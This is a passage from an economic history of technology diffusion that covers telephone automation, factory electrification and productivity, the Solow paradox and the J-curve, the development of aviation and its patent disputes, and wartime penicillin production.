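In 1920 about 65% of American telephone workers were operators, and most operators were young women. When a city switched to dial, the number of operators there fell by nearly half. AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70 to 80% fewer, but callers still wanted operators for long-distance calls and information. The companies also hired more clerks and mechanics, which limited the fall in total telephone employment in a converted city to about 30%.

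Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that converted at different dates to see how young women fared. Those who reached working age after the change were about as likely to have a job as they would have been without it. Some took clerical jobs that needed moderate skill, and others took less skilled service jobs, including new kinds of work.

The women already working as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross linked individuals from one census to the next and found that ten years later these women were more likely to have a lower-paid occupation or to have stopped working. The overall employment of young women doesn't show this loss, because new workers could choose a different job from the start, while experienced operators had to give up the one they knew.

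### From one drive shaft to a motor on every machine

The economic historian Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that in 1899, almost twenty years after Thomas Edison opened his first generating stations, about 3% of American homes had electric light and motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Electric light and electric motors both needed about two more decades to reach 50%. In the best-known explanation of why electricity took so long to bring economic benefits, David argued that factory owners first used motors as substitutes for steam engines and only later designed factories around them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traced this change through the engineering journals of the time.

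In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts ran from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. The shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory stopped. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and workers spent much of their time oiling the shafts and tightening the belts.

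The first factory motors, from about 1883, changed very little of this. A large motor replaced the steam engine and turned the same shafts. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill gained cheap electricity from a dam several miles up the river, but its weaving rooms worked as before.

In the 1890s some factories adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way. A foreman could run one department at night without turning the shafts in the others, and a breakdown stopped only one group. Group drive also allowed new kinds of buildings. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building. It would have been very awkward to drive the machines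 in all six wings from a single engine.

With unit drive, each machine had its own motor, which eliminated the shafts. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against this for all but the largest machines because the separate motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity of a motor shared by a group. A shared motor could be sized for the group's average load, since the machines rarely all ran at full power together, but a separate motor had to handle its machine's maximum load.

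Unit drive let owners redesign the factory. They could arrange machines in the order of production, so materials were carried back and forth less. Without overhead shafts, they could use travelling cranes anywhere in the building. Roofs no longer had to hold up heavy machinery, so buildings could be lighter, and single-story factories became practical.

These changes were worth far more than the energy that electricity saved. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. Devine quotes the engineer F. B. Crocker, who reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker's figures came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify and were pleased with the result, so the average factory would probably have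 gained less.

Most factory owners waited another twenty years, which seems odd if the gains were anywhere near that large in 1901. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) gives two reasons. Electricity was expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional power companies brought the price down, and owners already had factories that worked. Suppose an old factory makes a product for $90 in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric factory could make it for $75, plus $20 to pay for the building and equipment. Because the old factory is already paid for, replacing it would add $5 to the cost of each unit. But if the owner needs a new factory anyway, and one with shafts would also add $20 a unit, the product would cost $95 with motors and $110 with shafts. The new design therefore spread about as fast as companies built new factories, and they built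 a great many in the 1920s.

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

This table combines the electric share of factory power, as David, Devine, and David and Wright report it, with Devine's figures for productivity in American manufacturing, which he took from the economist John Kendrick:

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
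|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | about 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

A logistic curve drawn through the shares for 1899 and 1929, with a ceiling of 100%, rises from 10% to 90% in about 31 years. The time it took to reach 10% depends, as with hybrid corn, on the starting date. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) counts from the Niagara power line of 1896 and finds that motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years later. Counting from the first factory motor gives 21 years. The shares measure the motors' capacity, so the switch to unit drive raised the shares even where the machines did no extra work.

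Output per hour grew by 1.1 to 1.4% a year in the first two decades of the twentieth century and by 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, began to rise. David and Wright report that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year.

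Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception, transportation equipment, had done unusually well in the decade before. This suggests a common cause, and electricity is a good candidate. Industries that electrified more also raised their output per unit of capital more, and this relationship grew stronger during the decade.

David and Wright nevertheless think electricity alone is not a sufficient explanation, which qualifies David's original argument. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants had arrived each year. The war stopped them, and in the early 1920s Congress passed laws that kept most of them out. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly pay was 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices in general, than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Ford's moving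 assembly line was also spreading, partly because Ford was willing to explain it to other manufacturers, much as the Cornish engineers had done with their engines.

Higher wages gave firms a reason to reorganize work, and electric motors made reorganizing easier. In the 1920s, industries with larger gains in output per hour also tended to have larger gains in output per unit of capital. If higher wages had only led firms to replace workers with machines, output per hour would have risen but output per unit of capital would have fallen. The pattern fits David and Wright's view that higher wages and electric motors reinforced each other, but it doesn't show how much of the productivity surge either would have produced alone.

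Better evidence would have to come from individual factories, but such evidence is scarce because the original returns of the Census of Manufacturing no longer exist, as *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains. That study instead uses reports that North Carolina factories made to the state between 1905 and 1926.

### The Solow paradox

David wrote about electric motors in 1990 because economists were puzzled that productivity growth had slowed sharply even though American firms had been buying computers for decades. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," and the puzzle became known as the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that total factor productivity in the United States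 grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 and by 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

Some economists thought the statistics missed the benefits of computers, such as better service for customers. Others thought enthusiasts had exaggerated the benefits. David thought the gains were real but would come late, as they had with electricity.

He compared how far each technology had spread. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from all their durable equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. By this measure, computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had in 1900, twenty years before the surge in manufacturing.

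David also thought that offices were using computers much as the first electrified mills had used motors. Firms started with whatever was easiest to fit into their existing organization. An office worker with a personal computer could produce a better-looking letter, but she now had to deal with company templates, file storage, backups and software updates, and the rest of the office worked much as before.

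A simpler answer is that computers were spreading quickly but were still too small a part of the economy to add much to growth, as steam engines had been in 1800. David cites a calculation by the economist Daniel Sichel for 1987 to 1993, which uses the same growth accounting that Crafts applied to steam. Computer hardware grew by about 17% a year and earned 0.9% of national income, and software grew by about 15% a year and earned 0.7%. Together they added about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth.

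Crafts's figure is higher because it also covers communications equipment and the efficiency gains of the firms that made all this equipment. Since his figure exceeds even steam's peak contribution, the paradox may have come largely from expecting too much. David accepted the arithmetic behind Sichel's answer but said it did not explain why the rest of productivity growth had collapsed. He was right, because a small contribution from computers can't account for a fall of 1.4 points.

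American productivity growth recovered in the second half of the 1990s, which supports David's claim that the gains would come, but the timing fits less well. If computers in the late 1980s were at the stage motors had reached in 1900, the surge should have started around 2007, and by then the recovery of the 1990s was already over. The history of electricity was a good reason not to dismiss computers in 1987, but it was not a reliable way to predict when the boom would start or how long it would last.

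### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how the delay that David described affects national statistics. When a firm buys a machine, the statistics count it as investment, which is part of output. But when the firm pays its own staff to redesign the factory or retrain the workers, the statistics count the wages as a cost and usually record no output, even though the firm has made something it will use for years.

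Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make $100,000 worth of goods a year. It has 10 of them spend three years planning a new layout. They then go back to making goods, and the layout lets every worker produce 20% more. Suppose also that a year of planning is worth as much as the goods the planners would otherwise have made.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers on redesign | Measured output per worker | Output per worker including redesign |
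|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 to 3 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 onwards | 100 | 0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

In year 1 the firm makes $9 million of goods with 100 workers on its payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10%, to $90,000 per worker. But the firm still produces $10 million a year, of which $1 million is a new layout that statisticians don't count. In year 4 measured productivity rises by 33%, to $120,000, when the real rise is 20%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above where it started, roughly in the shape of a J.

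Even the 20% overstates the gain in efficiency, because part of it is an ordinary return on the $3 million of output the firm lost during the redesign. If the firm needs 20% a year on that sum to cover interest and the gradual ageing of the layout, that return accounts for $600,000 of the extra $2 million a year. The remaining $1.4 million, or 14%, is the true gain in efficiency. A statistician who doesn't know about the $3 million will count the full 20% as efficiency.

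For a whole economy, the error in measured productivity growth depends on how fast the uncounted investment is growing. Measured growth is too low while firms are investing more each year, and too high once the spending levels off and the results show up in sales. If our firm kept 10 workers on redesign permanently, its measured productivity would drop only in the first year, even though the statistics would still omit $1 million of output every year.

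American factories in 1900 may have been in the dip of the J-curve, since their owners were rearranging machines and retraining workers while measured productivity grew slowly. Nobody knows how much the owners spent on these changes, so we can't tell how much of the slow growth was due to mismeasurement. The J-curve can also be misused to excuse a disappointing product, because a technology that will never raise productivity looks the same in its early years as one that will.

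Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson tried to measure the effect for computers. They estimated that by the end of 2017 American total factor productivity was about 16% higher than the official figures showed, once they counted the investments that went with hardware and software. They inferred the size of those investments from stock prices, since investors valued firms with a lot of computer capital at much more than the equipment had cost. If investors overpaid for such firms, the estimate is too high.

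## Airplanes, 1799–1958

Unlike the first factory motors, which replaced working steam engines, airplanes had no existing machine to replace. For about a century nobody could sell one because nobody could make one fly. Meanwhile, inventors in several countries mostly shared what they learned. After the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903, inventors turned to patents and lawsuits, and governments became the main customers. In 1958, jet airliners began regular flights across the Atlantic, 159 years after the first design that looked like an airplane.

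### From Cayley to Chanute

Early designers of flying machines usually copied birds, whose wings both hold them up and push them forward. In 1799 the English landowner George Cayley engraved a different design on a silver disc. It had a fixed wing for lift, separate paddles to push it forward and a tail for steering. Inventors could then work on the wing, the engine and the controls separately.

Steam engines were too heavy for flight, so some experimenters concentrated on gliding. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal measured the lift of curved wings, published his results in 1889 and made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. He steered by swinging his body, much as a modern hang glider pilot does.

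Octave Chanute, an American railway engineer, collected and spread what others had learned. His series of articles, begun in 1891, became the book *Progress in Flying Machines* in 1894. He also wrote to experimenters abroad, and the Lilienthal Museum's *The Lilienthal-Chanute Correspondence* lists 12 known letters between him and the Lilienthal brothers. Chanute believed that full-sized gliders carrying a man were the "quickest, cheapest, and surest way" to learn what practical flight required. Because this advice was dangerous to follow, he decided to try it himself rather than only give it to others. He hired the experimenter A. M. Herring, who rebuilt a Lilienthal glider and built another to Chanute's design.

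The economist Peter Meyer compares this period to open-source software in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention*. Experimenters shared information through publications, clubs, letters and visits, and treated the hundreds of aeronautical patents before 1900 as publications instead of property. They invented collectively, like the Cornish engineers, but hardly any of them expected to make money. They wanted to see the problem solved and to get credit for helping.

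*Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (Meyer, 2025), a preliminary study of about 14,000 patents, finds few licences or lawsuits before 1908. Lilienthal patented a glider in 1893, and German officials filed it under "Sport". Lawrence Hargrave and Alberto Santos-Dumont, both leading inventors, refused on principle to patent their aircraft. The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that the inventors were generous, because a patent on a machine that can't fly isn't worth suing over. The letters, books and refusals to patent are stronger evidence.

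### What the Wrights took from others and what they added

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, began to study flight seriously after Lilienthal's death. In their own account, *The Early History of the Airplane* (Wright and Wright, republished in 2008), they acknowledge how much they read. They borrowed Lilienthal's curved wing and his plan of learning to glide before adding an engine. Their two-wing structure came from earlier designers, including Chanute, who spent several weeks at their camp in North Carolina in 1901 and visited again in the next two years.

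The Wrights' most important addition was control. Most of their predecessors wanted a machine that would right itself, usually with wings set in a shallow V. The Wrights concluded that such a machine would keep rocking and be safe only in calm air. Shifting the pilot's weight would not work on a large machine either, because gusts push harder on larger wings, while the pilot's weight stays the same.

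They let the pilot twist the wings instead. The side that met the air at a steeper angle rose, and the other side fell. But the steeper side also met more resistance and slowed down, which could dangerously turn the machine the wrong way. The brothers solved this with a movable rudder that worked with the twisting. A horizontal rudder at the front raised and lowered the nose, so the pilot could control the machine around all three axes.

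The Wrights also found that the existing data were wrong. Engineers calculated lift in pounds as k × S × V² × C, where S is the wing area in square feet, V the airspeed in miles an hour and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The usual value of k was 0.005, which came from John Smeaton, the builder of the improved Newcomen engine. The true value is about 0.0033. The Wrights' 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing and weighed about 240 pounds with its pilot. At 20 miles an hour and with C at 0.5, the old constant predicts 308 pounds of lift, enough to carry it, but the correct one gives about 203 pounds, which is too little.

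The brothers built a small wind tunnel and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in 2.5-degree steps. They used the results to design their 1902 glider, which made nearly 1,000 flights in two months. They then treated a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral and designed theirs by calculation. By their own figures, their propeller turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters' propellers.

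On December 17, 1903, the Wright brothers' powered machine flew four times. The first flight lasted 12 seconds and the last 59 seconds. Their machine still sometimes rolled over in turns, and they did not make flights of more than 20 miles until late 1905.

### Patents, lawsuits and the patent pool

The Wrights received their American patent in 1906. It covered every known way of keeping an airplane level from side to side, according to *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (Mowery, 2015). They still shared some technical data in 1908 with a group sponsored by Alexander Graham Bell, whose members included the motorcycle mechanic Glenn Curtiss. When Curtiss's side sold an airplane that drew on those data, the Wrights sued.

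Curtiss had tried to avoid the Wrights' patent by using separate movable flaps instead of twisting the wings, but an appeals court ruled in 1914 that the flaps infringed it. By then the Wright company had mostly replaced wing twisting with flaps very like Curtiss's. The company demanded $1,000 for every aircraft made in the United States, about a fifth of the price of a Wright biplane a few years earlier. German courts threw out the Wrights' German patents because the invention had already been published, and the French case was still unresolved when the patents expired in 1917.

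Many other inventors were also filing patents. Meyer finds that yearly filings in aeronautics grew by 5 to 7% a year for decades, then more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910. His count includes repeat filings of the same invention in different countries. Most people who entered the field from 1908 to 1910 soon left it. Companies owned about 10% of the patents just before the First World War and about 25% during it.

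According to the usual history, these disputes crippled American aviation until the government stepped in. The United States made only 49 aircraft in 1914, and no American-designed fighter fought in the war. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* reports that in February 1917 the House passed a measure to let the Army and Navy buy or compulsorily acquire any basic aircraft patent, and that in March the government's aeronautics committee, NACA, proposed a patent pool to the manufacturers. The manufacturers formed the pool that year, and members could use each other's patents for a fixed fee per aircraft. It lasted until 1975.

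Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that government officials invented the hold-up crisis to get patents cheaply. In their summary of the research, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014), they say that the Wrights licensed their patent early and never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing. They also say that the patent pool cut the royalty on the Wright patent to 1%, when Congress considered 5% fair for a single enemy-owned patent. According to *Patent Wars Sidebar*, an article on a website about the Wright brothers, the two researchers also found that production, patenting and investment all rose in the years before 1917.

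Patents probably did not paralyse the industry. But much of its growth before 1917 came from the prospect of war orders, which would have made even a $1,000 royalty worth paying. That growth is weaker evidence about the years from 1909 to 1914, when a small manufacturer with few customers had more reason to fear a lawsuit. A simpler explanation for the difference between American and European output in those years is that European armies bought airplanes and the American army bought very few.

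Katznelson and Howells also hypothesize that the pool's low royalties slowed innovation afterwards, noting that patenting fell and sales grew little for a decade. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* describes a precedent in sewing machines, where patenting and technical improvement both slowed after manufacturers formed a pool and recovered when it ended. For airplanes, though, the end of the war is enough to explain the fall in patenting and the weak sales. American output reached 14,000 aircraft in 1918, and military production was down to 263 in 1922. Civil production then doubled in 1927 and more than doubled in 1928, while the pool was still in force.

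### The learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer at Curtiss-Wright who was not related to the Wright brothers, published a formula for how the cost of an airplane falls as a factory builds more of them. He found that each doubling of the total number built cut the labour needed per airplane by about 20%. This relationship became known as the learning curve.

Suppose the first airplane takes L hours of labour. The second takes 0.8L, the fourth 0.8 × 0.8 × L, and after k doublings the figure is 0.8^k × L. Reaching unit n takes log₂(n) doublings, so unit n needs L × 0.8^(log₂ n) hours. This is the same as:

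labour for unit n = L × n^(-0.32)

The exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 0.8, which is about -0.32. (Wright applied his formula to the average labour for all units built so far, but many later users apply it to each unit, as here.) If the first airplane takes 100,000 hours, the others take:

| Unit | Hours of labour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 64,000 |
| 8 | 51,200 |
| 100 | about 23,000 |
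| 1,000 | about 11,000 |

The second airplane takes 20,000 fewer hours to build than the first. Between the 100th airplane and the 200th, the time needed to build each one falls by less than 5,000 hours.

The formula describes costs well, but it doesn't show that output caused them to fall. Factories also get better machine tools over time, and a product that becomes cheaper for some other reason sells more, which raises cumulative output. If output grows at a steady percentage each year, cumulative output soon grows at the same rate, and a formula based on time then fits the costs equally well.

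The Second World War provides a better test of whether production lowers costs, because governments ordered weapons to win the war, not because prices had fallen. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer used American wartime records in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) and attributed about half of the fall in costs to accumulated production and half to a time trend that would have continued without it. If that is right, a forecaster who attributes the whole fall to production will expect new orders to cut costs about twice as much as they do.

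Other things affect labour costs too. Mensforth, in *Airframe Production* (republished in 2019), says that spreading production over many sites to reduce the risk from bombing took a great deal of extra labour. Prices can also rise while a factory's workers are gaining experience. *The Jetmakers* reports that the price of the F-4 fighter more than doubled between 1963 and 1970, despite a long production run.

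### Airmail and the DC-3

After the First World War there were few paying passengers, and carrying mail kept the American airlines going. Congress opened airmail to private contractors in 1925, on generous terms. A 1930 law paid them for the space they provided, even if little mail filled it, and paid extra for aircraft with several engines, radio and navigation aids. Airlines therefore had a reason to buy larger and better-equipped aircraft, which could also carry people. Domestic traffic grew from about 85 million passenger-miles in 1930 to about 316 million in 1935. (A passenger-mile is one passenger carried one mile.)

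The Douglas DC-3 benefited most. This 21-seat, two-engine airliner entered service in 1936 and cost nearly 50% less to operate than the Ford Trimotor, introduced ten years earlier. It made up more than 86% of deliveries to the main American airlines from 1936 to 1941. Mowery attributes its success to the combination of many advances, most of them from outside Douglas. German engineers had developed its type of metal body. NACA had used its wind tunnels to develop the wing sections and an unpatented engine cover that greatly reduced drag. Other companies and government laboratories had improved the fuel and the alloys. No single patent covered the whole airplane, though many of its parts were patented.

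Airliners also improved a great deal after they went on sale. Between 1933 and 1956, the operating cost of two-engine airliners fell from 7.5 to 2.2 cents per seat-mile. The gains made after a type went on sale exceeded those that came with its first model. Airlines learned to maintain engines more cheaply, and manufacturers fitted better engines and lengthened the bodies to add seats.

From 1938 to 1978 the federal government controlled American airlines' fares and routes. The airlines couldn't compete much on price, so they competed on service and rushed to buy the newest aircraft. Small airlines that flew only within California weren't subject to these controls. They competed harder on price and were slower to adopt jets and pressurized cabins. Regulation therefore sped up airlines' adoption of new aircraft, but it also kept fares high, which must have slowed the spread of flying among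 the public.

### Jets and the plateau in speed

Frank Whittle applied for a British patent on a jet engine in 1930 but could not find enough money to develop it, and let the patent lapse in 1935. Separate teams in Germany were soon working on the same idea. The engine was not much use without faster airframes, because jets had a clear advantage only above about 450 miles an hour, which the airframes of the time could not reach. The British and German militaries paid for most of the early development. Between 1945 and 1982 the US Department of Defense paid for almost three quarters of all research in the American aircraft industry.

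Britain's de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in 1952. It had 36 seats and cost more to operate than the best propeller airliners, but passengers would pay extra for the speed. After a series of crashes, airlines stopped flying it in 1954. Two much larger jets followed, the Boeing 707 in 1958 and the Douglas DC-8 in 1959. Boeing had based the 707 partly on a tanker it was building for the Air Force, which paid for much of the development.

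Flying then became common. Airlines worldwide carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, according to the World Bank. These totals count each trip separately, so they do not measure the share of people who fly.

The speed of airliners stopped rising almost as soon as jets arrived. The DC-3 cruised at about 190 miles an hour, and 22 years later the 707 cruised three times as fast, at about 570. If the trend had continued, airliners would have reached about 1,400 miles an hour by 1976. The Anglo-French Concorde, which entered service that year, cruised at about 1,350.

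So engineers kept up with the trend, but few airlines wanted Concorde. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. Its sonic boom also led the United States and other countries to ban supersonic airliners over land. Only British Airways and Air France bought it. They flew 14 in total and retired them in 2003. Airliners today cruise at about the speed of the 707.

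Airliners stopped getting faster in 1958, but they kept improving by other measures. The Boeing 247 of 1933 carried 10 passengers at about 180 miles an hour, and the first Boeing 747s, in 1970, typically carried about 366 at about 560. Seats multiplied by speed, a common measure of an airliner's productivity, rose more than a hundredfold, as speed tripled and the number of seats grew about 37-fold.

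### Licences and accident investigation

Until 1926 an American needed no federal licence to fly passengers, and no federal inspector had to approve the aircraft. The industry's leaders asked for regulation because they thought the public would not fly without it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. The act came 23 years after the first flight, whereas steamboats had operated for 45 years before they got an effective safety law.

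The Act required the department to make the causes of accidents public, but the department at first published little about individual crashes. That became hard to defend in 1931, when a Fokker airliner crashed and killed the football coach Knute Rockne. The government stopped passenger flights in that type of aircraft, which had wooden wings, and airlines urgently needed a replacement. Boeing and Douglas responded with the all-metal designs that led to the DC-3.

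Investigators went much further with de Havilland's Comet. British engineers put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal cracked at the corner of a window opening. The official inquiry published its findings, so de Havilland's competitors could learn from them too.

On American domestic airlines, about 28 passengers died for every 100 million passenger-miles in 1930, about 3 in 1940 and about 1 in 1950. The 1930 rate represents only about 24 deaths, because so few people flew. Regulation was not the only reason for the improvement, since airlines also got metal aircraft, more reliable engines, radio and better weather reports in those years. Airlines adopted some of that equipment because the 1930 airmail law gave them extra pay for having it on their planes.

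## Antibiotics, 1928 to the present

War sped up the development of penicillin, as it did with jet engines. Alexander Fleming discovered this antibiotic (a drug that kills bacteria or stops them from growing) in 1928, but more than a decade passed before anyone made a usable medicine from it. American factories then went from making almost none to making enough for the whole country in about two years. Unlike steam engines, telephones and airplanes, antibiotics work less well the more people use them, because bacteria become resistant.

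### Why penicillin lay unused for a decade

Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that bacteria did not grow near a mould that had contaminated one of his dishes. He grew the mould in broth and found that the broth killed several dangerous kinds of bacteria. But it contained very little of the active substance, penicillin, quickly lost its strength, and was too impure to inject safely. Fleming was not a chemist and could not purify the penicillin. His 1929 paper did not emphasize medical uses, according to *Intellectual Property Rights and Pharmaceuticals* (Sampat, 2015), and few scientists took much notice.

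Others tried and also gave up. Around 1930, Cecil Paine, a doctor in Sheffield, cured eye infections in babies with crude penicillin but never published his results. In 1932 the chemist Harold Raistrick extracted penicillin from the broth into ether, then lost it when he evaporated the ether.

Most doctors at the time also doubted that any drug could cure a bacterial infection once it had reached the blood. That changed in 1935, when the German company Bayer released Prontosil, the first of the sulfa drugs. Their success encouraged researchers to look for something better, since the sulfa drugs had serious side effects and did nothing against tuberculosis.

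In 1938 Howard Florey, a pathologist at Oxford, and Ernst Chain, a biochemist in his department, chose penicillin as one of three antibacterial substances to study. The University of Oxford's *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution* describes how they struggled for money. Britain's Medical Research Council could offer only £25, and the Rockefeller Foundation in New York gave £1,500.

Their colleague Norman Heatley solved the problem that Raistrick could not. Penicillin moves from water into ether when the water is acidic, and back into water that is neutral or slightly alkaline. Heatley acidified the cold broth, shook it with ether, then shook the ether with slightly alkaline water. This process left many of the impurities behind. Chain freeze-dried the result into a brown powder that kept its strength.

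On May 25, 1940, Florey injected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci and gave four of them penicillin. By the next morning, only the four treated mice were alive. Larger experiments confirmed the result.

Treating a person took far more of the drug, so Heatley grew the mould in bedpans, biscuit tins and specially made ceramic pots. In February 1941 the team treated Albert Alexander, a policeman dying of an infection. He improved, and the team extracted penicillin from his urine to inject again, but the supply ran out and he died in March. The team had better results with five patients whose infections were less advanced.

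Most of the delay probably came from a lack of money and interest. A good chemist in 1930 could have used Heatley's methods, apart from freeze-drying, which was new. A determined team might have had penicillin several years earlier, though it still could not have made much.

### From bedpans to deep tanks

British drug companies were busy with war work and at first would not commit to an unproven drug. In the summer of 1941 Florey and Heatley flew to the United States, where officials sent them to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Its scientists were experts in fermentation (using microbes to make chemicals) and were looking for ways to use farm waste.

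Andrew Moyer, a microbiologist at Peoria, added corn steep liquor to the broth. This by-product of making cornstarch is rich in nitrogen, and with it the mould produced much more penicillin. The laboratory also looked for more productive moulds. The US Army sent soil from around the world, but the best strain came from a cantaloupe in a Peoria fruit market. Other American laboratories exposed its descendants to X-rays and ultraviolet light and kept the mutants that produced the most penicillin.

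The mould needs air, so in a pan or bottle it grew only on the surface of the broth. A factory that used this method needed thousands of small containers. In a deep tank, stirring and a stream of sterile air let the mould grow throughout the liquid, but stray bacteria could ruin the whole batch. The New York chemical company Pfizer already had the necessary experience from making citric acid by fermentation. It hesitated because penicillin would take capacity from profitable products, then bought a disused ice factory in 1943 and opened a deep-tank plant there the next year. The other large American producers soon copied it.

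Sampat reports that penicillin yields rose from 4 units per millilitre of broth in 1941 to 900 in 1944. (Units measure the drug's strength against bacteria.) Ignoring losses in purification, 100,000 units took 25 litres of broth at the 1941 yield and about a tenth of a litre at the 1944 yield. A 10,000-gallon tank of the 1944 broth held about 34 billion units.

That is more than the United States made in all of 1943. American output was 21 billion units in 1943, 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945, according to HistoryNet, though MIT Technology Review puts the 1945 figure at just over 6,800 billion. The Army took 85% of the 1944 output. A dose cost $20 in July 1943 and $0.55 by 1946, according to USDA's *Penicillin: Opening the Era of Antibiotics*.

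By the summer of 1945, about four years after Oxford researchers treated their first patients with penicillin, most Americans could buy it at a pharmacy. Doctors could use it with the syringes and skills they already had. Nearly all the other investment it required was in factories to make it, whereas electric motors had required thousands of separate owners to redesign their buildings.

### Why competing companies shared their results

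American executives did not want to pay for factories before the clinical trials were complete. They also feared that prosecutors might treat sharing information with competitors as a conspiracy under antitrust law. A senior official promised to waive the antitrust rules, and four companies agreed to begin production.

The Committee on Medical Research, which the government created in 1941 to organize medical research for the war, did much of the coordination. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) describes how the committee passed results between the companies and the Peoria laboratory, arranged meetings and settled disputes. The War Production Board, which managed American industry during the war, corresponded with 175 possible producers and eventually worked with 20, giving them equipment, advice and some money.

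Historians disagree about how willingly the companies shared information. The University of Oxford's account describes them exchanging it freely, while Sampat reports that the government forced them to share. Some companies also shared under private contracts. A letter in Wellcome Collection's *MRC/IC(P)/TRC Collaboration* (1943) shows that Merck and Squibb admitted Pfizer to their own exchange only in September 1943, under a formal agreement. The Cornish engineers, by contrast, had published their results every month for anyone to read.

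Quinn (2013) argues in *Rethinking Antibiotic Research and Development* that the wartime project succeeded through government stewardship, cooperation and open science, and that modern policy relies too much on financial rewards for companies. The sharing did matter, but the companies also had strong financial reasons to take part. Sampat notes that subsidies, technical help and a guaranteed market made the work profitable. The American government used guaranteed purchases again for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

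Companies lost little by helping one another while the Army would buy all the penicillin they could make. Bessen and Nuvolari applied the same reasoning to Cornish copper mines. It also predicts that sharing will stop once supply catches up with demand, and by 1946 American companies had become reluctant to discuss their methods.

Published papers were a poor substitute for this exchange. According to the University of Oxford, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union and China all tried and failed to manufacture penicillin during the war. The Netherlands came closer than this suggests. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that Dutch researchers developed their own production methods and had penicillin on the market in 1946. In Japan, Merck's scientists spent seven months teaching local companies to make the drug, and within three years the country could supply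 itself.

### What the wartime programme left behind

The Committee on Medical Research at first wrongly thought that chemical synthesis was more likely than mould fermentation to produce penicillin on a large scale. It spent a considerable sum on synthesis, which failed during the war. Fermentation succeeded because the government had supported both approaches.

Gross and Sampat studied how the medical subjects funded by the committee fared after the war. The committee's roughly 570 contracts cost about $400 million in 2024 dollars, less than 1% of what the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, now spends in a year. Among subjects that scientists had studied little before 1940, the funded ones produced 50 to 100% more papers a year after the war, relative to those without contracts, and the difference lasted until at least 1970. Drug categories that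 the committee had supported also yielded more new drugs in the 1950s and 1960s.

Gross and Sampat give two reasons to doubt that the committee simply chose subjects that were about to grow anyway. The little-studied subjects had hardly grown before the war, and subjects of military interest in the First World War, when there was no such programme, saw no comparable growth. Their evidence is weaker for drugs, because research on them was already increasing before 1940. Some of the later antibiotics would probably have arrived without the committee.

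### Streptomycin and the search for soil microbes

Selman Waksman, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, thought that soil microbes might produce substances that kill other microbes. His laboratory grew thousands of soil microbes beside disease-causing bacteria and looked for places where the bacteria did not grow. In 1943 his student Albert Schatz found streptomycin, which worked against tuberculosis.

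Merck had paid for some of the research in return for exclusive rights to any patents. Waksman persuaded the company to accept a non-exclusive licence so that competition would keep the price low.

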